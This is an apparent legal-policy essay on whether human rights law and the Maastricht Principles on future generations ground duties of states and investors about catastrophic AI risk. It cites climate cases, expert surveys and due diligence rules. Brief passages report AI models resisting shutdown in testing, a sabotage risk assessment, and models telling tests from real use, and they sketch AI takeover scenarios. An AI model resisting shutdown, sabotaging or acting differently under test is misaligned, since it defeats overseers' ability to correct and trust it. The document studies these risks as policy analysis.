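Future people's rights add different amounts to the case against different catastrophes:

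| Outcome | Rights of people alive in 2026 | Rights of people born later | What future people add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Life, for about eight billion people, including more than two billion children | Life, for those born before it happens; none for those it prevents | Little if it comes soon |
| Extinction after decades of decline | Life, food, health and family life, for those who live to see the decline | The same rights, for everyone born during the decline | Most of the victims, if the decline is long |
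| Collapse with survivors | Life, for those who die; food, water and health, for those who survive | Food, water, health and education, for each generation until recovery | Most of the victims, if recovery is very slow |
| Survival under permanent loss of freedom or human control | Privacy, free expression, political participation and self-determination | The same rights, for every later generation | Nearly all the victims |

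If AI killed everyone in 2028, an investor could recognise this as a human rights violation without the Maastricht Principles. A child born in 2025, for example, already has a right to life under treaties that almost every government has accepted.

Humanity might slowly go extinct without anyone deciding to kill it. AI-run companies and armies could gradually take over the farmland, water and energy that people need, until the last people died in, say, 2120. A woman born in 2070 would grow up hungry in a shrinking population. She would fit the definition of future generations in Principle 1, because in this scenario she will exist, and the people who allowed this would have violated her right to food.

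McKinnon defines near extinction by whether an "extinction mechanism" is at work, rather than by population size. An extinction mechanism is a process that will quickly reduce the population or kill everyone within a short time if it continues. Eight billion people could therefore be near extinction. A small group might not be, if it can reliably raise children. McKinnon notes that there may once have been only 2,000 to 5,000 *Homo sapiens*, and our ancestors lived in East Africa in populations of a few thousand for millennia.

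A population decline could also be voluntary. If people came to prefer AI companions and stopped having children, humanity could die out without any violation of the right to life. The last generation would still need food and care in old age, and would have a complaint if nobody had provided for them.

It may not be clear when extinction has happened. Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'* argues that this depends on what we value about human beings. If our descendants gradually replaced their bodies and brains with machines, some people would call this the end of humanity and others its next stage. A lawyer would have to decide whether these descendants still held *human* rights.

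In a collapse with survivors, the number of future victims depends mainly on how long recovery takes. Suppose 500 million people survive, their numbers stay level, and they live to 60 on average. About eight million babies would be born each year. If civilisation hadn't recovered after a thousand years, more than eight billion people would have been born since the collapse, about as many as are alive today. A review that counted only living people would leave them all out. Each could complain of living below a minimum standard, whether or not humanity eventually recovered.

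The rights of future people make the clearest difference when humanity survives but permanently loses control. Suppose that in 2050 everyone alive votes to hand over government to an AI system that nobody will ever be able to switch off. It governs well, and people are healthy and rich. The voters agreed to this, so it is hard to say that anyone violated their rights. But Sara, born in 2080, never agreed. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives citizens a right to take part in public affairs, directly or through representatives they freely choose. Even if the voters of 2050 could decide not to use that right themselves, they could not give it up on Sara's behalf.

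Sara's complaint would be against the government that held the vote and perhaps the company that built the system, not against the system itself. Both might no longer exist by 2080, which is a good reason to deal with the problem before the vote.

### Human rights as a basis for governing the risks

Lawyers have done much less work on these outcomes than on the climate. Silja Voeneky, a law professor at Freiburg, started early. In *Existential Risks, the Precautionary Principle, and Human Rights*, a project she pursued at Harvard in 2015 and 2016, she examined how far precaution could be linked to the rights to life, health and scientific freedom. In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), she asked whether binding human rights could support international rules on technologies that might kill most or all of humanity. She observed that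 people working on these risks had so far not used the human rights framework.

An advantage of Voeneky's approach is that it can address extinction without any theory about the unborn, because living people hold all three rights. But scientific freedom could also count against restrictions, since AI researchers have that right too. A government that wanted to ban a dangerous training run would have to justify interfering with that right, though protecting the lives of everyone on Earth should be enough if the danger is real.

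Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky wanted to build human rights into AI systems themselves. They outlined the idea in *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) and developed it in a longer paper in 2023. They worried that a capable system would follow narrow instructions to the letter while defeating their purpose, possibly with consequences as bad as extinction. They doubted that the world could agree on a full set of human values, but thought it could agree on negative rights, which require others to refrain from things like killing and torture.

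Under Bajgar and Horenovsky's plan, an AI system would first predict the effects of an action, then predict whether a body similar to the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. If so, it would not act. Producers would be legally obliged to prevent violations and would be liable if they failed. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggested that systems could learn from court decisions and from language models such as GPT-3, which is now outdated.

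Court decisions would be a poor guide to the rights of future people, because the claimants are nearly always alive. An AI system trained on these decisions might predict no violation in the vote of 2050, since every living person had agreed. Bajgar and Horenovsky expected lawmakers to add new rights as agreement on them emerged, and these could include rights for later generations. But lawmakers would have to add them before the system helped to organise the vote.

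In their 2025 Commentary, Basson and colleagues call for AI regulation based on human rights, with international cooperation so that companies can't exploit gaps between national rules. They cite the Global Digital Compact, in which governments promised in 2024 to establish safeguards for new technologies, including human rights due diligence and ways to obtain a remedy. A remedy could help the survivors of a collapse, but extinction would leave no one to receive it, so only the preventive part of the promise is useful against extinction.

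### The proposed crime of postericide

McKinnon went further than any of these writers by proposing a new international crime called postericide. It consists of "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

McKinnon chose near extinction because it has victims. The moral ideals behind international criminal law concern serious harm to people, and she doubts that they cover the loss of future knowledge or of humanity's value for its own sake. People living when humanity is near extinction would lose their security, meaning reliable access to things like food, health and safety from violence. Security depends on what will happen as well as on what people have today, so the interests of those not yet born matter too. Her argument therefore avoids the gap in Principle 1 without having to claim that anyone has a right to be born.

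Prosecutors could bring a charge of postericide before any disaster happened, as they can with drunk driving. They would have to show that the conduct was of a type that creates or worsens an extinction mechanism, and that the accused either intended the danger or knew about it and went ahead without justification. States and large companies would be most likely to commit the crime, but international courts try individuals, so the defendants would be people such as presidents and chief executives.

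McKinnon gives the example, among others, of a fossil fuel company that cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. When the company collapses in a financial crash, the spraying stops and temperatures rise sharply. An AI developer could create a similar danger if essential services came to depend on its systems and then all failed at once. But McKinnon counted AI among the dangers supported by far less evidence or reliable theory than climate change. Prosecutors would therefore find it harder to prove that training a particular model was the forbidden type of conduct.

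The crime would also not cover the permanent tyranny in which Sara lives. McKinnon accepts that a tyrannical world government could damage human security on a similar scale, but its subjects might be numerous, healthy and in no danger of dying out. A collapse would count only if it left the survivors facing an ongoing process that could drive them to extinction.

She raises two practical objections herself. Creating a crime this ambitious might weaken the already fragile system of international criminal law, and it might lead powerful people to hide what they are doing. The second objection is especially serious for AI. Anthropic has told investors that its technology could pose existential risks, and a prosecutor trying to prove recklessness would begin with statements like that. A chief executive who feared prosecution might stop making them, and pension funds would then lose some of their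 best information about the danger.

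## How likely and how foreseeable a harm must be

Sara can blame the people of 2027 for the tyranny she lives under only if they should have foreseen it. Almost anything a government or company does could eventually lead to disaster, so the law needs a way to separate real dangers from merely imaginable ones. The Maastricht experts use several tests for this, some much easier to meet than others.

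### What counts as a substantial risk

Principle 16 forbids states from creating or adding to a "substantial risk" of violating future people's rights. It covers risks that states should have foreseen as well as those they did foresee, so failing to look for a risk doesn't excuse a state.

Creating the risk is itself the breach, so the drafters compare the rule with tort law, where some courts have begun to hold people liable for increasing the chance of harm. A government that deploys AI in a way that has a one in five chance of ending in permanent tyranny breaches Principle 16 even if the tyranny never happens.

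Principle 29 applies the same idea to victims. Future generations count as victims if they face a "substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk" of violations. Basson and colleagues explain in their Commentary that this standard excludes a "theoretical possibility" but does not require the harm to come soon. They treat a risk as imminent if it directly threatens people, even if the harm will take decades to reach them.

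Their explanation of "substantial" is less helpful. They write that the harm or risk must be "more than detectable" and "significant", but need not be "serious". One of the decisions they cite is from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which used similar words to define *significant* harm and added that such harm need not be "substantial". The drafters have therefore defined "substantial" in words close to those the committee used for a lower threshold. The committee was also discussing how bad a harm must be, not how likely, so the explanation doesn't settle whether a 1% chance of catastrophe is a substantial risk.

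Elsewhere, Liebenberg and colleagues use different wording again:

| Provision | What it covers | How likely the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 9 | States preventing harm by anyone | "Reasonable grounds for concern" that violations may result |
| Principle 16 | States' own conduct | A foreseeable "substantial risk" |
| Principle 18(b) | States preventing dangerous circumstances | Circumstances "likely to result" in violations |
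| Principle 24(c) | States controlling companies | A "reasonably foreseeable risk" |
| Principle 29 | Who counts as a victim | A "substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk" |

A 1% chance of permanent tyranny could give reasonable grounds for concern, and it might be substantial, but nobody would call it likely.

### Four climate cases

Human rights courts have often required more than this. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual. Nobody can identify a person who will be born in 2080, and a risk to them isn't immediate in the ordinary sense. The drafters use four climate cases to argue for a more flexible test.

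The first is *Urgenda*. The Dutch government had aimed to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 30% from 1990 levels by 2020, but after 2011 it lowered this to an EU-wide target of 20% without giving a scientific reason. The Dutch foundation Urgenda sued, and a district court ordered a cut of at least 25%. The state lost appeals in 2018 and 2019, according to the University of Victoria's *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*.

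In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court held that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people involved, even if it will materialise only in the longer term. The worst effects of climate change were decades away and threatened much of the population rather than specific people. The court found that the state still had to act, because there was a "sufficiently genuine possibility" that the danger would materialise.

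They also rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, since each country had to do its part. The appeal court had already dismissed the state's warning that companies would move to countries with weaker rules, because the state had not shown that this would happen. Governments and AI developers often make a similar argument, that a rival will overtake them if they slow down. *Urgenda* suggests that a state needs evidence to rely on this argument. But the comparison isn't exact, because every ton of carbon adds to the same problem, whereas a single developer might cause an AI catastrophe by itself.

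*Urgenda* is less helpful on two other points. The foundation sued on behalf of current Dutch residents, and the appeal court expected the younger ones to suffer from climate change in their own lifetimes. The government also accepted the climate science and disputed only whether human rights law required it to act, whereas people disagree about whether the danger from AI exists.

The second case shows how hard it can be to win even when everyone accepts the danger. Ioane Teitiota moved from Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific country, to New Zealand in 2007, and New Zealand sent him back in 2015. He complained that rising seas had contaminated Kiribati's fresh water, damaged crops and caused deadly fights over land, and that the country would be uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years.

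The UN Human Rights Committee agreed that the risk to Teitiota was more than theoretical, so it considered his complaint. It also accepted that the sea would probably make Kiribati uninhabitable. But it found no violation of his right to life. Most members thought 10 to 15 years gave Kiribati and other countries time to protect people or move them. They also noted that a risk normally has to be personal to the complainant, whereas Teitiota described dangers everyone in Kiribati faced. The committee was reviewing whether New Zealand's decision had been clearly arbitrary or mistaken, which made his case harder to win.

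Two members dissented. Vasilka Sancin thought New Zealand should have had to show that the family would have safe drinking water. Duncan Laki Muhumuza thought the burden of proof on Teitiota was unreasonable and that it would be perverse to wait until deaths were frequent.

In *Sacchi v. Argentina*, 16 children from several countries complained that Argentina's emissions were harming them. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child found the harm reasonably foreseeable, partly because Argentina had signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. It used this finding to decide that Argentina could owe duties to children outside its borders. It then rejected the complaint because the children had not first tried the Argentine courts.

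As Basson and colleagues emphasise, the committee considered how climate change might affect the children throughout their lives, but it accepted them as victims because they had shown that they had personally experienced "real and significant harm". Some had asthma made worse by wildfire smoke, and others had caught malaria or dengue.

In the fourth case, *Billy v. Australia*, people living on four small islands in the Torres Strait complained for themselves and six of their children. Floods and erosion were damaging their land, and one man had lost his home in 2010. Australia argued that they were complaining about possible future harm. The UN Human Rights Committee disagreed, because serious effects had already occurred and were continuing. It rejected the claim based on the right to life, again reasoning that 10 to 15 years left time to act, and noted that Australia was building sea walls.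 But it found that Australia had violated their right to privacy, family and home and their right to culture, as Quist and Krafcik report in *Promising More than It Delivers*.

The drafters describe *Billy* as a finding that Australia violated the rights of present and future generations. But the complainants in all four cases were alive, and in the three UN cases they described harm that had already begun. The cases support the view that a risk can count even if it will take decades to materialise, but they don't show that people can be victims before they are born.

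The reasoning about 10 to 15 years assumes that people will still be able to intervene. On that assumption, it would seem to defeat any claim about 2080, since more than half a century remains for someone to act. But if AI systems took permanent control in 2035, nobody could use the next 45 years to protect Sara. What matters is how much time is left before the loss of control, and Amodei's warning in September 2026 suggests that it could be short.

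### Prevention, precaution and the burden of proof

Principle 9 is easier to meet than Principles 16 and 29. It combines prevention and precaution. Prevention applies to dangers that people already understand. For example, a state that licenses a chemical plant knows the chemicals are poisonous and has to make sure they don't leak. Precaution applies earlier, when scientists are still unsure whether an activity is harmful.

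The Inter-American Court of Human Rights set different thresholds for prevention and precaution in a 2017 opinion that the drafters cite. The duty of prevention covers a risk of significant damage. Precaution requires less proof but applies only to worse harm, when there are plausible signs that an activity could cause severe and irreversible damage.

Under Principle 9, states must consider the effects of conduct "singly or in aggregate". Considering aggregate effects is useful for AI because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. Every developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference, even if the releases together led to a disaster.

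The experts also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, and it grows with the scale, scope and irremediability of the threat. Suppose a company wants to train a model that some researchers think could escape human control. The company would have to show that the model was safe, even if the researchers had not proved that it could escape. It would also need stronger evidence than for a system that might miscalculate insurance premiums.

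Basson and colleagues call this the "established understanding" of precaution, which is an exaggeration. Two of their sources, the 1998 Wingspread Statement and the Earth Charter, are not law. They also cite a 2000 European Commission paper, but the Commission rejected a general rule shifting the burden of proof and supported the shift only in certain cases. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden. The majority in Teitiota's case also left the burden on him.

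Many governments require companies to show that medicines and aircraft are safe before people use them, so the proposal has precedent. But legislators chose those rules for particular products. A developer can't prove that a model will never do anything terrible, and a burden of proof that grew without limit would amount to a ban. Principle 9 is more workable if it means that developers must provide convincing evidence of safety, and stronger evidence when more is at stake.

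### Whether precaution applies outside the environment

The drafters write that Principle 9 is "not confined to environmental contexts", but most of the authorities they cite concern pollution, hazardous waste, biodiversity or the climate. Even their main human rights examples, such as the smelter at La Oroya, involve environmental damage.

Two of their sources do support a wider principle. In 1996 the European Union banned exports of British beef because of mad cow disease. Britain challenged the ban, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 1998, ruling that the authorities could act to protect human health before the seriousness of the danger was fully apparent. However, the ruling only permitted the authorities to act, whereas Principle 9 requires states to do so.

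The other source, the 2020 guidance on science and human rights from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, is more relevant to AI. It addresses science and technology in general, and its discussion of precaution covers unacceptable harm to people as well as the environment, including harm that is irreversible or unfair to future generations. The guidance isn't binding, but the committee was interpreting a treaty that most states have joined.

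There is reasonable support for applying precaution to AI, weaker support for a legal duty to do so, and still weaker support for a general rule that developers must prove their systems are safe.

### The evidence on AI

In *Sacchi*, the committee used Argentina's signature on climate treaties as evidence of what Argentina knew. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 offers similar evidence about AI, though it isn't a treaty. In it, the United States, China and more than 20 other countries recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. These countries would find it hard to argue later that such harm was unforeseeable.

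The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 experts in writing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February. They reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic had done so in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It did not wait for anyone to show that the model was dangerous, so in effect it accepted part of the burden of proof.

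Bengio and colleagues were more cautious about loss of control. They thought the systems of early 2026 lacked the capabilities needed for it but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less convincing. AI has advanced considerably since then, so their judgement about capabilities may no longer hold.

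Surveys can show what experts believe, though the answers depend on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. One group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group was asked how likely this was to happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%.

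These answers are inconsistent, because catastrophe from loss of control is only one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more likely than all kinds combined. The researchers were probably giving rough impressions, so it would be a mistake to treat 5% as a measurement. Their answers still show that concern about catastrophe is common in the field.

A smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), helps explain the disagreement. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek things like power and resources. Many experts may therefore have judged the risk without knowing one of the main arguments for expecting loss of control. Learning about it might make some of them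 more worried, though others might find it unconvincing.

Forecasters have given lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI specialists. In 2025 the institute checked the short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' view of the technology, but it doesn't show that the specialists were right about the danger, because the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about extinction.

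Even the lower figure, 0.38%, is not obviously negligible. Spread evenly over the period, it is about one chance in 20,000 each year. The US nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year, even though such an accident might not kill anyone. Few people would accept a risk of human extinction half that large.

### The case for scepticism

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that forecasters can't reliably estimate the probability of extinction from AI, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Multiplying such an estimate by eight billion deaths gives an equally unreliable result.

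*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Companies and governments have to adapt to each new use, and they can add safeguards as they go. A business that gave an unreliable system control over something important would soon regret it, and others would learn from the mistake. On this view, a model's ability to pass difficult tests is weak evidence of how much power people will let it have.

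Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (disaster caused by AI systems pursuing the wrong goals) a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero. This resembles the "theoretical possibility" that Basson and colleagues exclude. It differs from the climate cases, where scientists could already measure sea-level rise.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against drastic measures based on a single estimate. It is less reassuring if developers keep giving their systems more autonomy because competitors do, since a company may then take a risk it would prefer to avoid. It also applies less well to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to start a pandemic won't add safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best response to misuse is often to strengthen other defences, such as protection against pandemics, which would be worth having whatever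 happens with AI.

### What developers have disclosed

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users or developers. The company concluded that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. This is evidence against treating every model as a substantial risk. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the finding doesn't apply to the far more capable models that followed.

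In November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model. He said that no incident prompted the decision, so this was precaution in the ordinary sense. The delay supports the view that those closest to the danger can foresee it, but it isn't evidence of how likely the danger is. The delay wouldn't satisfy Principle 9 by itself, because Anthropic would have to show in January that the work had made training safe enough.

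### When experts disagree

An AI catastrophe can be foreseeable even if experts disagree about the risk. Suppose five engineers inspect a bridge, and three think it will stand while two think it may fall. If it collapses, the owner can't say that nobody could have foreseen it. But Principles 16 and 29 also require the risk to be substantial, and disagreement among experts makes it harder to say that it is.

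Precaution is meant for this kind of uncertainty, but disagreement among experts shouldn't be enough to trigger it, or a few determined pessimists could block any activity. There must also be plausible signs of danger, which vary with the type of catastrophe.

The evidence of risk is strongest for biological weapons, because developers have tested what their models can do and found results worrying enough to act on. This risk probably meets the substantial-risk test for people now alive. To harm people born in 2080, an attack would also have to cause a collapse that lasted until then, which is less likely.

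There is some experimental evidence of the risk of loss of control, including Anthropic's disclosure that its models had tried to resist shutdown during testing. Such tests show that the behaviour is possible, but they can't show that a system would succeed in the real world. This evidence gives reasonable grounds for concern under Principle 9, but informed people can disagree about whether it shows a substantial risk.

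It is harder to test whether a small group could use AI to take permanent power, because the evidence comes mostly from history and politics. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey, and AI could make many of them unnecessary. This is a plausible reason for concern, but nobody has a good way to estimate how likely such a takeover is.

### Sunstein's objection

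The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, if a regulator approves a new drug before it is certainly safe, patients could suffer serious side effects, but if it delays approval, patients could die of the disease the drug treats. A rule against risking serious harm therefore forbids both approval and delay.

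The same is true of AI. Faster progress might lead to a catastrophe, but slower progress might delay cures or let a less careful developer take the lead. Ordering a pause is also conduct that could affect future people, so under Principle 9 a government might have to prove that the pause was safe.

One reply is that irreversible harms are different. If we slow down too much, we can speed up again, but we may never recover from losing control of AI. Sunstein accepted part of this in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), where he supported special precautions against catastrophes and thought it could be worth paying to keep options open. But he also pointed out that many ordinary losses are irreversible. For example, someone who dies a year before a cure arrives can't benefit from it later.

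The reply is more convincing for people born in 2080 than for people alive now. Suppose a five-year delay moves a cure for Alzheimer's disease from 2035 to 2040. The delay would be a terrible loss for someone who died of the disease in 2037, but the cure would still arrive 40 years before Sara was born. Because discoveries build on each other, medicine in her time might be a few years behind where it would have been. That is a much smaller loss than living under a tyranny that began in 2035.

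A permanent ban, by contrast, could deprive every later generation of cures. Enforcing it might also require intrusive surveillance that could be difficult to remove. Sunstein's argument is therefore a serious objection to a permanent ban but a weak one to a delay of a few months for safety testing.

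## Whether business due diligence covers people not yet born

Most of the Maastricht tests for risk apply to states, which, unlike a pension fund, can order a few months of safety testing. A pension fund's own responsibility could come from two texts. Governments endorsed the UN Guiding Principles, but those don't mention future generations. Principle 25 of the Maastricht Principles mentions them repeatedly, but only experts have adopted it.

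### Principle 25 and the UN Guiding Principles

Liebenberg and colleagues took much of Principle 25 from the UN text, but changed some important details:

| | UN Guiding Principles | Maastricht Principle 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rights | Those of "others" | Those of future generations |
| Strength | Businesses "should" respect them | Businesses "must" respect them |
| Policy | A public commitment to respect human rights | A clear commitment to respect future generations' human rights |
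| Due diligence | Harms the business may cause, contribute to or be directly linked to | Potential harms from its activities, products and services "in all their business relationships" |
| Remedy | For harms it has caused or contributed to | For "the adverse effects of their actions" |
| Liability | Largely a matter for national law | Accountability "under international law" |

For an investor, the most important words are "all their business relationships", in Principle 25(b). Under Principle 25(a), businesses must not cause or contribute to harm, and a fund with a small stake in Anthropic would usually do neither. But the fund has a business relationship with Anthropic, so under 25(b) it would have to look for potential harms to people born in 2080.

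A fund could object that 25(b) covers only harms from its own activities, and that training an AI model is the developer's activity. The sentence is awkward and can be read this way, but the drafters explain in their Commentary that they are using the UN's definition of due diligence, which includes harms directly linked to a business through another company.

The UN text is also clearer about how to respond to harm. It has a separate rule for harms directly linked to a business, whereas Principle 25 has no such rule and doesn't mention leverage. A fund that accepted the Maastricht Principles would therefore still need the UN text to decide what to do.

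### What counts as a "potential" impact

The United Nations asks businesses to assess "actual and potential" impacts on human rights. Businesses should remedy impacts that have already occurred and prevent or reduce potential ones.

Potential impacts could include future harm to anyone, whenever they are born, or only to people alive now. The narrower reading would cover a child born in 2025 who might live under a tyranny in 2080, but not Sara, who will be born in 2080.

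Several parts of the UN text support the narrow reading. It describes due diligence as a way to understand effects on "specific people", and contrasts risks to the company with risks to "rights-holders". It lists groups that may need particular attention, including children, women, Indigenous peoples and migrant workers, but not future generations. Under the text, businesses should also consult the people they might harm and hear their complaints, which is possible only with living people.

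Under Principle 20(c)(iv) of the Maastricht Principles, states should make businesses carry out impact assessments "explicitly including impacts on the rights of future generations". There would be less need to make this explicit if ordinary assessments clearly covered those impacts, so even the Maastricht experts seem to have had some doubt that they do.

But the narrow reading has an unacceptable consequence. Suppose a company decides in 2026 to build a baby formula factory that will open in 2028. Every baby who drinks the first batch will be born after the decision. If potential impacts include only harm to people alive in 2026, the company can leave the risk of contaminated formula out of its assessment, or count only the parents' grief.

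A defender of the narrow reading could reasonably reply that the babies count because they will have rights by the time they drink the formula, but Sara will also have rights by the time she loses her freedom. The difference is how far ahead the company has to look. A ten-year cut-off, for example, would include the babies and exclude Sara, but the UN text contains no such cut-off.

The formula company doesn't know who its customers' babies will be. It only needs to know that babies will drink the product and what contamination would do to them, which weakens the argument about "specific people". The assessment can also go ahead without interviews, because the UN text lets a business consult experts instead.

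General wording often covers cases that nobody had in mind when it was written. The governments that endorsed the text in 2011 weren't thinking of language models, yet few people would conclude that AI developers are exempt. The text could likewise cover people born in 2080, even though those governments probably weren't thinking of them either.

The broad reading is therefore the better one. It also works whether or not future people already have rights.

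The UN text expects more of large businesses than small ones, but it lets a business with too many relationships to examine start where the risk to human rights is most significant. A fund that owns 3,000 companies therefore doesn't have to produce a forecast for 2080 for each of them. It might begin with frontier AI developers and companies that handle nuclear waste, and spend less time on its shares in hotels. It would also have to apply some test of foreseeability, because otherwise it could never finish.

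### Whether the duty is legally binding

The Commentary to the Maastricht Principles says that businesses must treat the duty to respect future people's rights as "legally obligatory upon them", because states are required to make businesses respect those rights.

This doesn't follow. Suppose a treaty requires governments to make carmakers fit airbags. A government that never passes the necessary law has broken the treaty. A carmaker that sells cars without airbags in that country may be behaving badly, but it hasn't broken any law.

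The UN text likewise separates the responsibility to respect human rights from legal liability, which national law mostly defines. Olivier De Schutter, the UN Special Rapporteur on Extreme Poverty and Human Rights, wrote in *Towards a Social Economy* (2021) that giving companies a "responsibility" instead of a duty was a concession made to reach consensus. He endorsed the Maastricht Principles two years later.

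States may have a duty to close this gap. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has said that states have "a positive duty to adopt a legal framework" requiring businesses to carry out due diligence. But Backer argues in *Human Rights Due Diligence in the U.N. Guiding Principles* that the UN Guiding Principles neither require nor forbid such laws. He accepts that compulsory due diligence may be the better policy, but thinks it is a mistake to present that policy choice as a requirement of the text.

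Denmark has ratified the treaty that the committee interprets, but the United States has only signed it. If the committee is right, the treaty requires Denmark to make PKA carry out due diligence on its investments, but it doesn't require the United States to make Anthropic do the same.

The drafters rely heavily on two judgments from 2023. In one, the La Oroya case, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered a smelter that had polluted a Peruvian town's air, water and soil with lead and other metals. Nearly all the town's children had dangerously high levels of these metals in their blood, and the court described the town as a "sacrifice zone".

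The judges wrote that companies have the first responsibility for their own conduct and must take preventive measures themselves. States must make companies whose operations pose a significant risk to human rights follow a "stricter due diligence process". The drafters say this applies especially when the risk affects children and disadvantaged groups across generations.

Lead is a good example of why a business should think about people who aren't born yet. The body stores it in the bones, so a girl who grows up near a smelter can pass some of it to her baby during a pregnancy many years later. A company that assessed only the danger to the town's current residents would miss the risk to that baby.

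However, the court linked fairness between generations mainly to children already alive, and it could find only Peru in breach. It wrote that the smelter's owners should pay for the environmental damage, but it can't rule against a company. It can't rule against the United States either, because that country never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights.

The other case, *LIDHO v. Côte d'Ivoire*, concerned toxic waste from a ship that the multinational Trafigura had chartered. In 2006 contractors dumped the waste around Abidjan, where it polluted the air and groundwater. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote that human rights duties fall mainly on states, but responsibility is also "incumbent on companies, notably, multinational companies". It cited the UN Guiding Principles in support, then held Côte d'Ivoire responsible for the violations.

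Judge Blaise Tchikaya dissented because he wanted the court to hold the company directly responsible. He wrote that the court "should horizontally extend" the obligations in the African Charter to powerful multinationals. The lawyers Solomon Dersso and Elsabé Boshoff also thought the court had missed an opportunity. Their criticism makes sense only if the court had not made companies directly liable.

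The drafters also cite a British case on parent companies. Zambian farmers said that a copper plant had polluted their water, and sued the plant's operator and its British parent company, Vedanta. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court decided only that the farmers had an arguable case, which they could take to trial in England. The drafters incorrectly write that the court held that Vedanta owed the farmers a duty of care.

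Their argument depended on how far Vedanta had intervened in running the plant. A pension fund with a fraction of 1% of Anthropic's shares, and no say in how it trains its models, would be much harder to sue on this basis. Investors may also stay out of a company's safety decisions to avoid becoming liable for them, which is the opposite of what the UN wants them to do.

These judgments show that courts take the UN Guiding Principles seriously when deciding what states must require of companies. None of them supports the claim that international law already requires businesses to carry out due diligence for people born in 2080.

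### Newer rules and guidance

The UN Guiding Principles are not legally binding, but they have had a lot of influence. According to *UNGPs at 15* (2026), an article by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, investors have built them into their frameworks, and supply chain rules are based on them.

In June 2024 the EU adopted a directive requiring some companies to carry out due diligence. Less than a year later the European Commission proposed scaling it back, and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights objected. The UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights and the Environment (2022) had wanted due diligence laws to cover institutional investors and banks as well as large manufacturers and their suppliers.

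Making due diligence compulsory wouldn't settle whether it covers future people. A law can require a fund to look for potential harms without specifying to whom, and a judge would then have to choose between the same two readings. Lawmakers could avoid this by naming future generations in the law, as the Maastricht experts recommend.

The most relevant new text for AI is a due diligence guide that the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, approved in January. It explains how companies can apply the OECD's existing standards for multinational enterprises and for AI. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the organisation's website, presents the guide as a tool for businesses that invest in AI as well as those that develop or use it, so it is relevant to pension funds too.

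The OECD aims to help businesses address "adverse impacts" in general, so a fund that accepts the broad reading of the UN text could include impacts on people born in 2080 here too. But OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, had lobbied for stronger wording. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* says the final text fails to identify many of the risks AI poses to people and the environment. OECD Watch still considers the guide useful because it applies the OECD's risk-based approach to AI. A fund that wanted to study permanent loss of control would probably need other sources as well.

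The Council of Europe's AI treaty doesn't mention the rights of future generations, but one provision could help them indirectly. Under it, governments should ensure that information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies. If a country had an official representing future generations, its government could authorise that official to see these records.

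The UN comes closer to the Maastricht position in guidance for its own agencies. It says that future generations will include people of all ages, so it is important to consider "needs and rights across the life course". This is stronger than the phrase "needs and interests" in the 2024 declaration. But guidance for UN agencies is weak evidence of what companies must do.

### Who could speak for future people

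Under Principle 22, future generations must have meaningful and effective representation in decisions that may affect their human rights. States must create the necessary bodies and guarantee their independence. The experts suggest ombudspersons, guardians, trustees, commissioners and reserved seats in parliament.

Principle 22 doesn't require companies to appoint anyone, but the drafters' commentary on Principle 25 says businesses should consult representatives of future generations and experts on long-term effects at every stage of due diligence.

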